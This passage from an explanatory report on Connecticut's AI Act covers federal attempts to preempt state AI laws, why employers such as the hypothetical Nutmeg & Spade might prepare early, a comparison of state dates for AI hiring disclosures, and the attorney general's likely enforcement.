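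The threat of a federal challenge is real. Elon Musk's AI company sued over Colorado's AI law, and the Justice Department intervened to pause its enforcement, Jones reported. Tim Plunkett of Harris Beach Murtha told her that if he were running a state, he would be watching the federal agencies "very closely". But a federal trial court's ruling in Colorado wouldn't bind a court in Connecticut, and when the suit began, Colorado's law went much further than Connecticut's employment notice requirements. The Justice Department would have to make a separate case against requiring employers to name their software on a form.

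Congress could override state AI laws directly, but it has repeatedly failed to do so. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, and that Congress later declined to put a similar measure in the annual defense bill. Meanwhile, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

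According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a bipartisan House draft from 2026 would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The bill might displace the Act's protections for staff at frontier developers, but it probably would not excuse an employer from telling job applicants about software that ranks them.

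The Senate draft looked broader. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on September 14 that the draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. This might have tempted a company to put its preparations aside two weeks before October 1, but on September 28 *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs.

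Democrats then won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) concluded in early December that the result wouldn't end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard. Nutmeg & Spade would therefore be taking a risk if it left its ranker's contract unchanged in the hope that Congress would act by October 2027.

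A federal override would also give employers less relief than they might expect. Even if Congress canceled every AI-specific rule in the Act, a woman rejected by Nutmeg & Spade's ranker could still bring a discrimination complaint under general employment law, and the company would still need to explain her score.

### Reasons to start early

Frontier developers and large generators such as InkOwl couldn't wait, because their duties began on October 1 and a possible change in 2027 didn't excuse failing to comply in 2026.

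For an ordinary employer, the main problem with waiting was that getting information and contract terms from a vendor can take time. Asking for them takes little effort and is useful even if the legislature later weakens the rule, because the employer also needs to understand the ranker to defend itself in a discrimination case.

Other states provide a stronger reason for employers that recruit outside Connecticut. The start dates below for Illinois and Colorado come from AI Law Tracker:

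| State | Start for employers | Main disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | January 1, 2026 | Notice that the employer uses AI in decisions such as hiring |
| Colorado | January 1, 2027 | Explanation of the tool's role within 30 days after an adverse outcome |
| California | January 1, 2027 | Notice before use, covering the tool's logic, its output and the right to opt out |
| Connecticut | October 1, 2027 | Notice before the decision, including the tool's trade name, the data and its sources |

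Illinois also prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. California's notice requirement comes from regulations under its privacy act, which has its own size thresholds. Colorado amended its law in May 2026 and continued to cover employment decisions, according to Mondaq.

If Nutmeg & Spade opens a remote job to people in Chicago, Denver and Los Angeles, Connecticut's notice requirement takes effect after those in Illinois, Colorado and California. By January 2027 at the latest, the company needs to know what its ranker does, and for Illinois it should have known a year earlier. Once it knows this, the Connecticut notice takes little extra work.

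A company that hires only in Hartford doesn't have this problem. It could reasonably leave the notice until the summer of 2027 if it had already listed its tools, saved its records and dealt with its vendor. Postponing those tasks too was a poor risk, because a few days of work could have spared an employer a long argument over scores it could no longer explain.

### Enforcement since October 1

It is unclear whether the attorney general has taken any action under the Act since October 1. His office can investigate a company privately for months before it sues or announces a settlement, so a lack of news wouldn't prove that it isn't investigating anyone.

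He also had little to enforce in the first two months, because the rules on employment notices and AI companions hadn't started yet. So an employer can't tell from a quiet autumn how strict his office will be in October 2027.

Tong's public statements suggest he won't ignore the Act. In his September notice, he described Connecticut as protecting people through "legislation and litigation" and accused large technology companies of knowingly behaving recklessly. He seems more likely to target a developer or companion app early on than a garden tool company with a late notice.

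The first challenge to Nutmeg & Spade is more likely to come from a rejected applicant, who doesn't have to wait for the attorney general to act.
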